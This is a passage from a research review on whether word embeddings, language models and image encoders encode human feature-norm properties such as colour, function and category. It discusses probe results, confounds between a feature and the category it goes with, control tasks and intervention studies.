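| is large | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| is yellow | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
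| is white | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| **Average of 13 attributive** | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The embeddings that did best on the attributive features averaged 0.37 on them and 0.73 on the taxonomic ones. The attributive features had more positive concepts on average (61, against 42), so a shortage of examples can't explain the gap. Still, 0.37 is well above chance, since guessing based only on how common these features are would score about 0.11.

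Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that a category name is easy to read from representations because it bundles many other features. Birds have wings and beaks, lay eggs and fly, so even if each of these features leaves only a faint trace in text, the traces add up, whereas white things have little in common besides their color. The norms fit this account. For each feature, the researchers found the five other features with the most similar patterns across concepts and averaged their correlations with it, which gave 0.62 for taxonomic features and 0.32 for attributive ones.

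The gap probably looks wider than it is, for two reasons. The researchers dropped attributive features that nearly coincide with a category, such as "has feathers" and "lives in water". That makes sense for testing whether embeddings carry anything beyond the category, but it removes the features a probe would have found most easily, so 0.37 is not the score of a typical non-taxonomic feature. The labels are also likely to be worse for colours than for categories. Most people asked about a robin will write that it is a bird, but for many white things, fewer than five people write "is white".

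Lucy and Gauthier made a narrower claim, that embeddings capture perceptual features poorly. They formed this hypothesis while exploring the McRae norms, then tested it on the CSLB norms by comparing the median F1 score of perceptual features with that of functional and taxonomic features pooled together. For GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, the median for perceptual features was lower by 7.7 to 24.0 points (95% confidence interval). For word2vec, the interval was 7.1 to 20.6. For GloVe vectors trained on a much smaller collection of Wikipedia and news text, it was −1.3 to 15.7, so the difference could have been zero. In that third set of vectors, functional features did far worse than perceptual ones.

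The deficit therefore held for two of three embeddings, and the choice of comparison group helped it along. Taxonomic features were already known to be easy, and pooling them with functional features raises the bar that perceptual features have to clear. Encyclopedic features are awkward for the hypothesis too. Lucy and Gauthier left them out of the test because the category is such a mixture, but their median was well below that of every other type in all three embeddings. If embeddings lacked only what the senses supply, one would not expect "is collectable" to be among the failures. (In fairness, many of the low scorers filed under "encyclopedic" are ordinary attributes such as "is fresh" and "is filling".)

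Scores also varied widely within each type of feature. Among visual features, "has a shell" and "has whiskers" scored above 50 out of 100, while "is triangular" and "is curved" scored below 50. "Is juicy" scored well, but "is chewy" scored badly. Even some category names, including "is a vessel" and "is a home", scored badly. Many of the high-scoring visual features name parts, such as legs or an engine, which tend to belong to a particular kind of thing, whereas almost any kind of thing can be curved.

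GloVe and word2vec mostly succeeded and failed on the same features, with a correlation of 0.83 between their scores, although they use different algorithms and learned from different text. Lucy and Gauthier offer two explanations. The norms may be at fault, if some features are unusually hard to predict or have many missing labels. Alternatively, both embeddings learn from the words that appear near a given word, and those words may not reveal certain features. The researchers could not distinguish these explanations with such small datasets. Later studies help by filling in the missing labels or by testing networks that never learned from text.

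### Language models and their layers

Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019), in *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, collected fresh human judgements for every pairing of 514 objects with 50 features, which largely solved the problem of missing labels. They trained classifiers to predict whether an object and a feature go together, and tested them on 103 new objects. They used GloVe and two early language models, ELMo and BERT, and gave the language models short sentences such as "An accordion is squishy."

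They also ran two tasks about actions, using objects that people had labelled in photographs. One was to match objects with what people do to them, such as wearing boots. The other was to match actions directly with features. For example, a thing that someone plugs in uses electricity, and a thing that someone pours coffee into holds liquid. The table shows F1 scores pooled over all pairs.

| | Object and feature | Object and action | Action and feature |
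|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| GloVe | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| ELMo | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| BERT | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Human expert | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

For the first task, the researchers trained a small network on top of the GloVe and ELMo vectors, but they retrained the whole BERT model, which they found vital for good performance. BERT's leading score of 0.74 therefore measures both what its vectors already contained and what the model can learn from a few hundred labelled objects.

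Forbes and colleagues emphasize the results in the last column. They argue that text often mentions boots together with wearing, but people rarely write that plugging something in means it uses electricity, because every reader knows this. Scores on this task were lowest for perceptual features and highest for functional ones. They conclude that neural models could gain this skill only through new designs, not more data. The human comparison is weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests. The expert's pooled score was only 0.40, barely above BERT's. The human advantage is large only when the scores are averaged action by action (0.65 against 0.36) or feature by feature (0.67 against 0.25), and the expert judged just 50 examples per task.

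Derby, Miller and Devereux (2021), in *Representation and Pre-Activation of Lexical-Semantic Knowledge in Neural Language Models*, returned to frozen vectors to examine where in a model the features can be found. They used GPT-2, a 24-layer model from OpenAI, and an older LSTM language model, which processes one word at a time and carries a running memory. For each word, they collected up to 500 sentences and averaged the model's vectors at two points, just before the model processed the word and just after. They then trained a regularised probe for each CSLB feature and scored it on held-out concepts.

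| F1 score × 100 | LSTM, after the word | GPT-2, before the word | GPT-2, after the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomic | 62.8 | 52.0 | 62.8 |
| Other perceptual | 40.0 | 38.1 | 44.0 |
| Functional | 39.1 | 35.3 | 42.7 |
| Visual | 39.3 | 36.3 | 42.5 |
| Encyclopedic | 33.9 | 30.9 | 37.7 |
| All features | 41.1 | 38.4 | 45.7 |

The GPT-2 columns give the best layer for each row, which was always between layers 21 and 23. Scores rose through the model and then dropped at the last layer, which fits what Tikhomirova and Wulff later found for other word measures. By contrast, the similarity of two words' vectors matched human similarity ratings best in layers 2 to 8. So a word's general associations are available early in the model, while its individual features are easiest to read much later. Derby and colleagues suggest that the features help the model predict the next words. After *turtle*,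 words about shells and swimming become more likely, so it is useful for the upper layers to carry that information.

The score in the middle column is surprisingly high. The probes score 38.4 on vectors taken before GPT-2 has processed the word *turtle*, compared with 45.7 afterwards. Much of what a probe can read about turtles is therefore available from the kinds of sentence that lead up to the word.

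These results also weaken the claim of a perceptual deficit. Visual features score 42.5 and functional features 42.7, and other perceptual features, such as sounds and tastes, score slightly higher than both. Only taxonomic features score clearly above the rest, and encyclopedic features again score lowest. The LSTM shows the same pattern, so it is not unique to newer models. The contrast Lucy and Gauthier reported may have come largely from the taxonomic half of their comparison group.

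### Text and pictures compared

Oneata and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far, with 16 trained networks and one untrained one. They tested 278 features on the objects in THINGS, using GPT-4o to label whether each object has each feature. They used the same simple probes for every network and scored them by F1 selectivity, which is the F1 score minus the score expected from guessing.

| Network | What it learned from | F1 selectivity |
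|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | pictures with captions | 50.1 |
| PaliGemma | pictures with text, starting from SigLIP | 49.9 |
| Gemma | text | 49.8 |
| CLIP, image encoder | pictures with captions | 48.4 |
| Swin-V2 | pictures | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | pictures with text | 46.8 |
| DeBERTa | text | 45.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | pictures with text, starting from CLIP | 45.0 |
| DINOv2 | pictures | 44.5 |
| Numberbatch | text and a graph of word relations | 44.1 |
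| MaxViT, large training set | 14 million labelled pictures | 43.3 |
| CLIP, text encoder | captions with pictures | 43.0 |
| FastText | text | 40.2 |
| GloVe | text | 39.1 |
| ViT-MAE | pictures | 35.6 |
| MaxViT, small training set | 1.3 million labelled pictures | 29.0 |
| SigLIP, untrained | nothing | 15.4 |

Gemma, a text-only language model, and SigLIP, an encoder trained on billions of captioned pictures, score about equally and higher than the other models. SigLIP's probes find only 58% of the objects that have a given feature, on average, and about a third of their positive predictions are wrong. Gemma's figures are nearly the same.

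More surprisingly, Swin-V2 and DINOv2, two encoders trained only on pictures, both beat GloVe and FastText, which learned from hundreds of billions of words. Oneata and colleagues stress that the image encoders never had to learn that two pictures show the same kind of thing. DINOv2, for example, learns by making its vectors for different views of one picture agree, with no labels for the objects shown or for what people do with them.

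Oneata and colleagues describe Swin-V2 as trained without labels, by filling in hidden patches of pictures from ImageNet-21K. But those pictures come with category labels, and it is unclear from the name of the version they used whether its training included them. This matters for their conclusion that labels seem to make encoders worse at capturing human features, because it rests on Swin-V2 beating MaxViT, which was trained on the same collection with labels. The two models also differ in architecture. DINOv2 is a safer example of what a model can learn from pictures alone, and its score of 44.5 is still higher than that of every pure word embedding in the table.

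#### Results by type of feature

Taxonomic features were easy to read from all the networks, as in every earlier study, and so were features of visible motion and taste. As expected, image encoders beat the word embeddings on colour, but they also did at least as well as the word embeddings, and to some extent the language models, on functional and encyclopedic features.

That was unexpected because such features aren't visible in the picture. A photograph of a kettle on a white background doesn't show that people boil water in it, and a photograph of a fruit doesn't show that it grows on trees. Text contains such facts, often stated outright, so if either kind of training had an advantage, it should have been training on text.

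The likely reason is that looks go with uses. Things with a blade and a handle are mostly for cutting, and things with fins mostly live in water, so an encoder that groups objects by shape has also grouped them roughly by what they do. Backgrounds help as well, since photographs of boats tend to contain water. Four features for which Oneata and colleagues give separate scores show how uneven this is:

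| F1 selectivity | Swin-V2 (pictures) | CLIP image encoder | CLIP text encoder | Gemma (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has 4 legs | 78.5 | 76.6 | 71.6 | 75.7 |
| tastes sweet | 72.9 | 72.9 | 59.8 | 71.8 |
| made of wood | 46.1 | 47.8 | 43.8 | 49.7 |
| is dangerous | 38.7 | 44.8 | 38.9 | 51.0 |

The vision model Swin-V2 scores slightly higher than the text-trained Gemma on sweetness, even though sweetness isn't visible. Nearly all sweet things are foods, which are recognisable by sight, so the probe may need little more than the category. Scores in this study tend to be higher for features confined to one category. "Is dangerous" applies across categories, from tigers to firearms, and Gemma leads on it by 12 points. Pia Sommerauer and Antske Fokkens had already found in 2018 that word embeddings encode this feature reliably. Gemma also leads on "made of wood", which is more surprising because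 the norms class that feature as visual.

#### Why networks fail on the same features

Oneata and colleagues also compared the networks feature by feature. Networks trained on the same kind of material had the most similar profiles, but the correlations were high throughout. "Is a mammal" was generally the easiest feature to read from the networks, and "different sizes" was consistently the hardest.

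This bears on the question that Lucy and Gauthier left open. Image encoders do not learn from which words occur together, so if they fail on the same features as GloVe, the limits of text can't be the whole explanation. Missing labels can't be either, because GPT-4o gave an answer for every pair. Some features are probably hard to predict from any source. For example, "different sizes" describes how a kind of object varies, and it is more or less true of nearly everything people make. A labeller has to choose a cutoff, and a probe is unlikely to learn the same one.

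### Colour in black-and-white pictures

An image encoder's good score on colour is hard to interpret because the colour is in the picture. A probe that predicts "yellow" for a banana may only be detecting the colour of the pixels. In a follow-up with one author in common, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026, *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*) removed the colour from the images.

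The researchers gathered pictures of 708 kinds of object, each with one usual colour from a set of ten. Many came from Wikidata, where most entries with a single colour were Pokémon characters, so the researchers kept only 50 of them. They converted the pictures to greyscale and evened out the brightness, so that a lighter grey would not reveal that an object was usually yellow. Then they trained probes to predict the usual colour and tested them on kinds of object not used in training.

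The base-sized DINOv2 reached 77.0% accuracy with colour pictures, 48.6% with grey pictures, and 43.8% with the brightness evened out. Always giving the most common colour would score 14.0%, and all five encoders in the study beat that baseline. CLIP, which learned from captions, had no clear advantage over encoders that learned from pictures alone. Accuracy rose with the size of DINOv2, from 41.8% for the smallest version to 48.0% for the largest.

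Chen and colleagues checked whether the grey pictures still contained traces of the original colour. They took pictures in which someone had recoloured an object, such as a blue strawberry, and turned those grey too. Probes could not recover the false colour, but they could still recover the usual one. In another check, one probe predicted the object and another predicted the colour. In the later layers of four of the encoders, the predicted colour was the usual colour of the predicted object about 55 to 65% of the time, whether or not that object was correct.

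So these encoders carry some information about an object's usual colour, and this information correlates with the kind of object it is. The drop from 77.0% to 43.8% also shows how much of an ordinary colour score can come from the pixels. Image encoders did better on colour features in earlier tests partly because the images showed the colours.

### Single units inside a model

A probe combines all the numbers in a vector, so a good score doesn't show that the network has a single component for the feature. To look for such components, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct each of the model's vectors as a sum of a few building blocks chosen from many thousands. Each unit of the autoencoder corresponds to one block, and researchers hope that each unit will be active for one recognisable thing.

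The norms seem well suited to testing whether individual units in a network correspond to individual features. For "has a shell", a researcher could look for a unit that is active for turtles, snails and walnuts but inactive for chairs, then repeat the search for every other feature. No published study appears to have matched units to listed features one by one. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, sorted the units of two language models by meaning, but used the McRae norms only to check that their results did not depend on how they had grouped the units.

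The closest work uses ratings instead of feature lists. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) examined autoencoders for two Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters. They found candidate units that were active when the model was about to produce nouns of a given kind, such as nouns tied to the senses, then compared each unit's activity with people's ratings of 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, taste or smell, and emotion. For most scales, including the sensory ones, the best unit's activity correlated with people's ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8. The ratings the models gave in words were furthest from people's on the sensory scales. Scales for space, quantity and time had lower correlations with unit activity.

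These are the best matches among many candidates, which makes them look somewhat better than they are. The units are also broader than the scales, and some respond to words unrelated to the sense in question. Turning a unit up had roughly the expected effect. Holding the sensory unit at a high value made the smaller model list 5.3% more sensory and motor features when describing abstract words, and doing the same with the social unit made it list 14.7% more social features. A unit that broadly tracks how much a word has to do with the senses is still much less specific than a unit for "is chewy" would be.

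### How much of the perceptual deficit is left?

Results from language models contradict the strong claim that text carries little perceptual knowledge. GPT-2's vectors are as good for visual features as for functional ones, and Gemma's average score matches the best image encoder's. But recent work on a much larger model found a gap in particular kinds of feature, which averages can hide.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave the text-only model Llama-3-70B a few worked examples followed by a description, such as "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky", and took the vector from which the model would produce *moon*. They used these vectors to predict people's ratings of things on particular scales, such as how fast or large various animals are. The predictions correlated with the ratings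 at above 0.5 for 48 of 52 combinations of category and scale, with a median of 0.82. The model had learned about size and speed, which are perceptual features, from text.

The model's vectors were less accurate at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. The predictions were right 52% of the time, compared with 33% by chance and a ceiling of about 68% set by people's own consistency. They were worst when people had chosen by colour or texture. A direct comparison between the vectors and the dimensions behind people's choices also showed the largest gaps for colour, followed by texture and shape. However, people made those choices from photographs, and a model that was given no photographs has no information about the colour of the particular car shown. Part of the gap may therefore come from details of the photographs rather than from what the model has learned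 about the objects.

Evidence is mixed on whether training a language model on pictures as well as text helps it learn what text leaves out. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, tested whether a model's vector for a sensory adjective was closer to a synonym than to an opposite, as *small* should be closer to *little* than to *big*. Guessing would score 50%. Qwen2-7B scored 63.3%, and a version also trained on pictures scored 63.0%. In three other such pairs of models, the scores also differed by less than a percentage point. Most models did worse on visual words than on words for the other senses, but CLIP was an exception and had the highest visual score, 75.4%.

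GPT-2 scored 50.4% on this test, about chance. Low scores here may reflect a long-standing problem with learning from text more than a lack of information about size, because opposites such as *small* and *big* appear in nearly the same sentences. Yang and colleagues also took their vectors from the last layer, where Derby and colleagues had seen GPT-2's scores fall.

Other results are mixed on whether training on pictures helps. *Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) compared Llama models with matching versions trained on pictures, giving both only text as input, and found that the picture-trained versions' ratings of how concrete words are were closer to people's. But *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) cites a study in which text-only models captured experience-based meaning better than models trained on both text and pictures. Outsiders can't probe the internal vectors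 of closed models, so the largest language model in any of these probing tests is Llama-3-70B, from 2024. It is unknown whether the gap has narrowed in the strongest current models.

Colour is the most persistent weakness. "Is white" and "is yellow" were among the worst features for word embeddings in 2015, and colour was still the largest gap for a 70-billion-parameter model ten years later. One reason may be reporting bias, a term Chen and colleagues take from earlier work. People tend to write down what is unusual and leave out what is obvious, so they are more likely to mention the colour of a green banana than of a yellow one. Xu and colleagues draw a parallel with people blind from birth, who learn about the look of things largely by inference and whose knowledge of colour differs markedly from that of sighted people.

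## Do the probes find the feature, or only the category it goes with?

A probe can score well without detecting the feature it was trained on, because features tend to occur together. A probe trained on "has a beak", for example, may detect birds instead. If two features, such as "is an animal" and "breathes", are true of exactly the same concepts in a dataset, their labels are identical. Training then produces the same probe for both, and the score can't be used to tell which feature it detects.

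Most features overlap only partly, but that can be enough for a high score. Take an invented dataset of 500 concepts that includes 100 foods. Sixty of the foods are sweet, and nothing else is. A probe that has learned to detect food, and has learned nothing about taste, gives these answers for "tastes sweet":

| | Sweet | Not sweet |
|---|---|---|
| Probe answers yes (all the foods) | 60 | 40 |
| Probe answers no (everything else) | 0 | 400 |

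A probe that labels every food as sweet can have perfect recall and a precision of 0.60, for an F1 score of 0.75. Random guessing at the feature's true rate would score 0.12. The probe's selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is therefore 0.63, even though it doesn't separate honey from cheese. Oneata and colleagues raise this worry about their own results on "tastes good" and "tastes sweet", two features that apply only to foods in their data. Many motion features, such as "eats grass", likewise apply only to some animals.

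In *Towards Interpretable, Data-derived Distributional Semantic Representations for Reasoning*, Sommerauer, Fokkens and Vossen describe a dataset for "is red" in which the positive examples are red fruits and the negative examples are green garden plants. A classifier would do well on this dataset, but it could be relying on sweetness, on how people use fruit, or on the fact that many of the red things are berries. They suggest choosing positive and negative examples that can't be separated by overall similarity. For "flies", *seagull* and *penguin* make a useful pair, but *seagull* and *table* do not. The positive examples should also have little in common apart from the feature. *COMPS* (2022) uses pairs like *robin* and *penguin* to test language models with sentences.

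### Similar words with and without the feature

Two of these researchers, Sommerauer and Fokkens, had already tried a test of this kind in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not* (2018). Using word2vec vectors and features from the CSLB norms, they compared two ways of identifying the concepts that have a feature. The first uses only overall similarity, averaging the vectors of the known positive examples and assigning the feature to the words nearest that average. They tried between 100 and 1,000 nearest words and reported results for whichever number worked best for each feature. The second is a trained classifier, either a logistic regression or a small neural network, which they tested on one left-out word at a time.

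If both methods do well, the feature may just correlate with general similarity. If only the classifier does well, the vectors probably encode something more specific to the feature. If both fail, the vectors may not encode the feature at all.

The test also needs words known to lack the feature, and the norms don't supply them, because people leave out features that are true. They listed "is a bird" for *falcon*, but not "is an animal". Sommerauer and Fokkens first inferred the missing labels from categories, since every bird is an animal and foods don't have wheels. These labels were mostly right, but they made the test too easy. Nearly all the things without wheels were foods, animals or plants, so a classifier could succeed by recognising vehicles. The researchers therefore collected words close to the positive examples and asked crowd workers whether the feature applied to each one.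 For wheels, they started from *car*, *sledge* and *ship*. The workers could answer yes, mostly, possibly or no. The researchers kept the clear cases and checked disagreements by hand.

They also committed to predictions for 11 features, which each of them wrote down separately before they agreed on a list. They expected text to reflect how things behave and what people do with them, so it should contain evidence of danger, killing and cooking. Being a certain colour or made of wood seldom affects how a thing behaves, so they expected classifiers to fail on those features.

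The table gives F1 scores for nine of the features. The "always yes" column gives the score for answering yes every time, which follows from the numbers of positive and negative examples.

| Feature | Predicted to be learnable | Always yes | Nearest neighbours | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is dangerous (crowd-checked) | yes | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| kills (crowd-checked) | yes | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
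| is used in cooking | yes | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| is found in seas (crowd-checked) | possibly | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| has wheels | possibly | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| made of wood | no | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| is black | no | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| is red | no | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| is yellow | no | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.47 |

For "is dangerous", the classifier scores 0.86 and the neighbour method 0.61, but this gap overstates the classifier's success. Because 131 of the 215 words in that set are dangerous, answering yes every time would also beat the neighbour method, and the classifier's gain over that baseline is closer to 10 points than 25. The neighbour method does poorly here because it searches around a single average point, and guns, tigers and drugs don't cluster around one point. A fairer comparison would use a classifier given only each word's similarity to the average. Sommerauer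 and Fokkens leave this for future work.

For "has wheels", the classifiers and the neighbours both score at least 0.90, so by the study's reasoning the scores can't show whether the classifiers detect wheels or only vehicles in general. The individual answers are more informative, because the classifiers, unlike the neighbours, correctly labelled a sled and a skidoo as having no wheels and a unicycle and an ambulance as having them.

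The results for red and yellow matched the predictions, with logistic regression scoring barely above a baseline that always answers "yes". The neural network reached 0.64 on yellow but stayed within a few points of logistic regression elsewhere in the table. The results for black and wood were unexpected, which Sommerauer and Fokkens attributed to categories, because many of the black things were animals and many of the things not made of wood were animals or foods. That explanation is plausible, but they had too few crowd judgements to test it for either feature. They could run the test for danger, where removing the easy negatives lowered the score only from 0.88 to 0.86.

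It is also hard to explain the individual answers on danger by any one category. The neighbour method mostly picked weapons and found no dangerous animals. The classifiers labelled *rhinoceros* dangerous but not *giraffe* or *zebra*, and they also recognised cocaine and hepatitis C as dangerous. The neural network correctly rejected *imitation pistol* and *screwdriver* too.

So the design can rule out a classifier that detects only one compact group of similar words, but not one that detects several such groups, say weapons, large wild animals and hard drugs, without representing danger itself in its weights. Leaving out one word at a time makes it easier for such a classifier to succeed, because the other guns stay in the training set when it is tested on "rifle". Sommerauer and Fokkens suggest leaving out whole categories instead. If a classifier trained on weapons and drugs could then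 pick out the dangerous animals, detecting separate groups would no longer explain its success.

They came closest to this with words such as *chicken*, *rabbit* and *turkey*, which name both animals and foods. They trained classifiers on words with only one of the two meanings and tested them on a set that included the ambiguous words. Logistic regression scored 0.36 on "is food", whereas always answering yes would have scored 0.79. The classifiers were right only about each word's main meaning. These words can have a feature without belonging mainly to the category that goes with it, and the classifiers' answers followed the category. Word2vec may be partly responsible, because it has a single vector for all uses of *chicken*, so the more common use can obscure the other.

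### Features confined to one category

In a first run on the unedited norms, Sommerauer and Fokkens found that scores were higher for features whose concepts were more similar to one another. The rank correlation was 0.72 for the neighbour method, which depends on similarity by design, but it was still 0.52 for logistic regression. The feature "is played" scored 0.98, while "is heavy" scored 0.17.

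Oneata and colleagues looked for the same pattern across 278 features and 17 networks. The THINGS dataset groups objects into broad categories such as food and animals, which they call supercategories. For each feature, they calculated the share of its concepts in a single supercategory, then correlated that share with the probes' F1 selectivity.

| Network | Correlation |
|---|---|
| CLIP, image encoder | 0.594 |
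| FastText | 0.578 |
| GloVe | 0.564 |
| SigLIP | 0.561 |
| DINOv2 | 0.552 |
| Gemma | 0.543 |
| DeBERTa | 0.536 |
| ViT-MAE | 0.495 |
| MaxViT, small training set | 0.413 |
| SigLIP, untrained | 0.339 |

The correlation is between 0.536 and 0.594 for 14 of the 16 trained networks, whether they learned from text, pictures or both. With 278 features, differences this small mean little, so there is no sign that the better networks depend less on categories. The squared correlations are 0.29 to 0.35, so the share accounts for about a third of the variation in scores between features.

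Features confined to one category may be easier to probe for other reasons, such as clearer labels. For example, it is easier to decide which things eat grass than which come in different sizes. The result therefore doesn't show that a third of each score is due to the category. The other two thirds includes noise and differences in how common the features are, as well as any knowledge of the features.

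The share is a crude measure too. Oneata and colleagues describe it as showing how precise a detector of the supercategory would be, but their definition gives the detector's recall. A feature that is true of only five concepts, all of them animals, has a share of 100%, although a probe that labelled every animal positive would perform very poorly on it. A measure that also took precision into account might correlate more strongly with the scores.

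Even the untrained network does better on features confined to one category, so some of the correlation comes from the pictures rather than from training. We can't use the untrained network's lower correlation to estimate how much, because most of its scores are poor, which leaves less variation to explain.

### Controls that keep the category

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks don't help with this problem, because random labels are unrelated to both the category and the feature. A probe for "tastes sweet" that only detects food will easily beat a control with random labels, just as it beat the guesser in the invented example.

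A better control would preserve the link with the category and destroy everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control for a different problem, with a reasoning step's position in place of the category. Its probes predict whether transplanting a vector from a given step of a language model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier steps succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early the step was. The control shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position, which leaves each position's success rate intact. All 50 probes had a higher AUROC (the probability of ranking a random success above a random failure) than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

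The same method would work for norms. A researcher would shuffle the "tastes sweet" labels among the foods only, so that 60 of the 100 foods were still labelled sweet, but not the same 60. A probe trained on these labels could learn only that sweet things are foods. The real probe's advantage over this one would measure how much information the vectors contain about sweetness beyond the category. Oneata and colleagues, who call their correlations an initial analysis, could run this control on the data they already have.

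### From readable to used

Even a probe that passed that test would show only that the feature is readable from the network's vectors, not that the network uses it. Probes can read some features even from the untrained copy of SigLIP, which has not learned to use them. To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers perform an intervention, in which they change that information inside the model and check whether the output changes accordingly.

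Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, did this with 28 scales such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly. For each scale they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one word's vector from the other's, and averaged the results to get a direction. They then moved a word along that direction in the input layer of three Gemma 3 models:

$$w' = w + 0.35\,\lVert w \rVert\, d$$

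Here $w$ is the word's vector, $\lVert w \rVert$ is its length, and $d$ is the unit vector in the chosen direction. They shrank or stretched $w'$ to the length of $w$ and asked the model about the word on a different scale. For example, they might move *winter* towards *beautiful* and ask whether the model associated winter more with *kind* or *cruel*.

*Winter* became kinder as well as more beautiful. Across pairs of scales, this kind of side effect was proportional to the cosine between the two directions. This follows from simple geometry if the model computes each quality from the word's position along that quality's direction. If two directions have a cosine of 0.3, moving a word by 1 along one also moves it by 0.3 along the other. Many pairs had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. In the smallest model, which has 1 billion parameters, side effects averaged about 10 percentage points for the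 most closely aligned pairs. They were weaker but still substantial in the models with 12 billion and 27 billion parameters.

A follow-up, *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026), changed the vectors in the middle layers of two Llama models, only at the positions of the word itself. The side effects again followed the cosines. Both the side effects and the intended effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 3-billion-parameter one, so the larger model seems harder to alter in general rather than better at keeping qualities apart.

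The overlap between directions partly reflects meaning. The cosines between the directions closely match how people's ratings correlate across scales (a correlation of 0.76 in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma). When Kozlowski and colleagues applied a transformation that removes much of the overlap, the words' positions on the scales matched human ratings about 20% less well. A probe stripped of everything that correlates with its feature might therefore be a worse match for what people mean by the feature.

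Even category membership is not cleanly separate from similarity. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) asked four models whether objects from THINGS had an invented property, for example whether robins are daxable, given that birds are. "Daxable" means nothing, so the models had to rely on how robins and birds are related. The researchers then searched for the part of the model's internal vector that encodes "a robin is a kind of bird". To test a candidate, they replaced its value with the one from another question and checked whether the answer changed as it should.

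In the largest model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, the swaps worked 85% of the time on a balanced set of questions, but only 67% of the time on a harder set of members relatively unlike their category and non-members that resemble it. The similarity measure came from people's choices of the odd one out among three objects, and by this measure a bee is closer to the average bird than a penguin is. With a similarity measure derived from text, the drop was smaller, from 90% to 85%. A control similar to Hewitt and Liang's replaced *yes* and *no* with the irrelevant words *chart* and *view*, and the swaps always worked less well with these words.

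*TAXI* (2024) offers a way to test the link between category and features. It edits a model to put a thing in a new category, then checks whether the features that should change do so and whether those common to both categories stay the same.

No published study appears to have trained a probe for a feature in the McRae or CSLB norms, moved a model's vectors along the probe's weights, and then measured the effect on the model's answers about that feature and related ones. The closest work is *RAVEL*, a benchmark by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), which includes the category, colour, size and texture of several hundred physical objects but takes those objects from a dataset about colour rather than from norms.

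Huang and colleagues gave Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, a prompt about the colour of one object. They then replaced part of its internal vector with the same part from a prompt about another object. If that part carries colour, the model should answer with the second object's colour, and its answers about the first object's category, size and texture should not change. The table shows the results for their best method, which trains on both requirements at once, next to the accuracy of ordinary linear probes on new objects.

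| Attribute | Probe accuracy, new objects | Swap changes the answer, new objects | Swap changes the answer, familiar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 90% | 50% | 73% |
| Colour | 49% | 20% | 62% |
| Size | 86% | 20% | 46% |
| Texture | 75% | 47% | 65% |

For familiar objects (ones the method had trained on, tested here with new wording), swapping colour gave the second object's colour 62% of the time and left the other attributes unchanged 83% of the time. To that extent, the model uses colour information separate from the category. But the colour swap worked only 20% of the time for new objects, so the method may have learned something about particular objects instead of a general direction for colour.

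The gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses is clearest for size. A probe predicts size correctly for 86% of new objects, but the swap changes the model's answer for only 20%. The model may rely on something other than what the probe reads. The method may also have missed the right part of the vector, because it looked only at the last token of the object's name, and a model can carry the same information in several places.

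## What do language models say about features when asked in words?

Researchers can also test a language model without looking inside it, by measuring the probability it assigns to the words in a sentence such as "A robin can fly", or by leaving a blank and checking which words it ranks as most probable. Neither method requires training a probe, so there is no risk of overfitting to a feature with only five positive examples, and there is no layer to choose. A correct answer also depends on information that the model uses, at least for that sentence, whereas a probe may read information that the model does not use.

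*COMPS*, by Kanishka Misra, Julia Rayz and Allyson Ettinger, adds that a probe can't distinguish two features that belong to exactly the same concepts, but sentences that name each feature can show that a model is more accurate on one than the other.

The results of these tests depend on how the prompt is worded. A model may fail because a prompt is unusual, or succeed because *robin* and *fly* often appear together in text. The tests also don't show where in the model the information is, and they can't be used on an image encoder that has no language. Most published results date from before 2025 and come from models far weaker than today's, so they are more useful for learning how such tests go wrong than for judging what current models know.

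### Guessing the concept from its features

Weir, Poliak and Van Durme (2020), in *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, turned the CSLB norms into fill-in-the-blank prompts. They tested two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was trained on much more text. For "A ___ has fur", the larger RoBERTa's top guesses were *dog*, *cat* and *fox*. Adding that the thing is big and has claws changed them to *cat*, *bear* and *lion*. With five more features, including being brown and living in woods, *bear* came first.

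They did this for 266 concepts, adding up to ten features one at a time in order of production frequency. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is an average over all concepts. A concept counts as 1 if the model ranks the right word first, 1/2 if second, and 1/5 if fifth. RoBERTa-large scored 0.23 with one feature. With ten, the four models scored between about 0.5 and 0.85, and RoBERTa-large scored highest.

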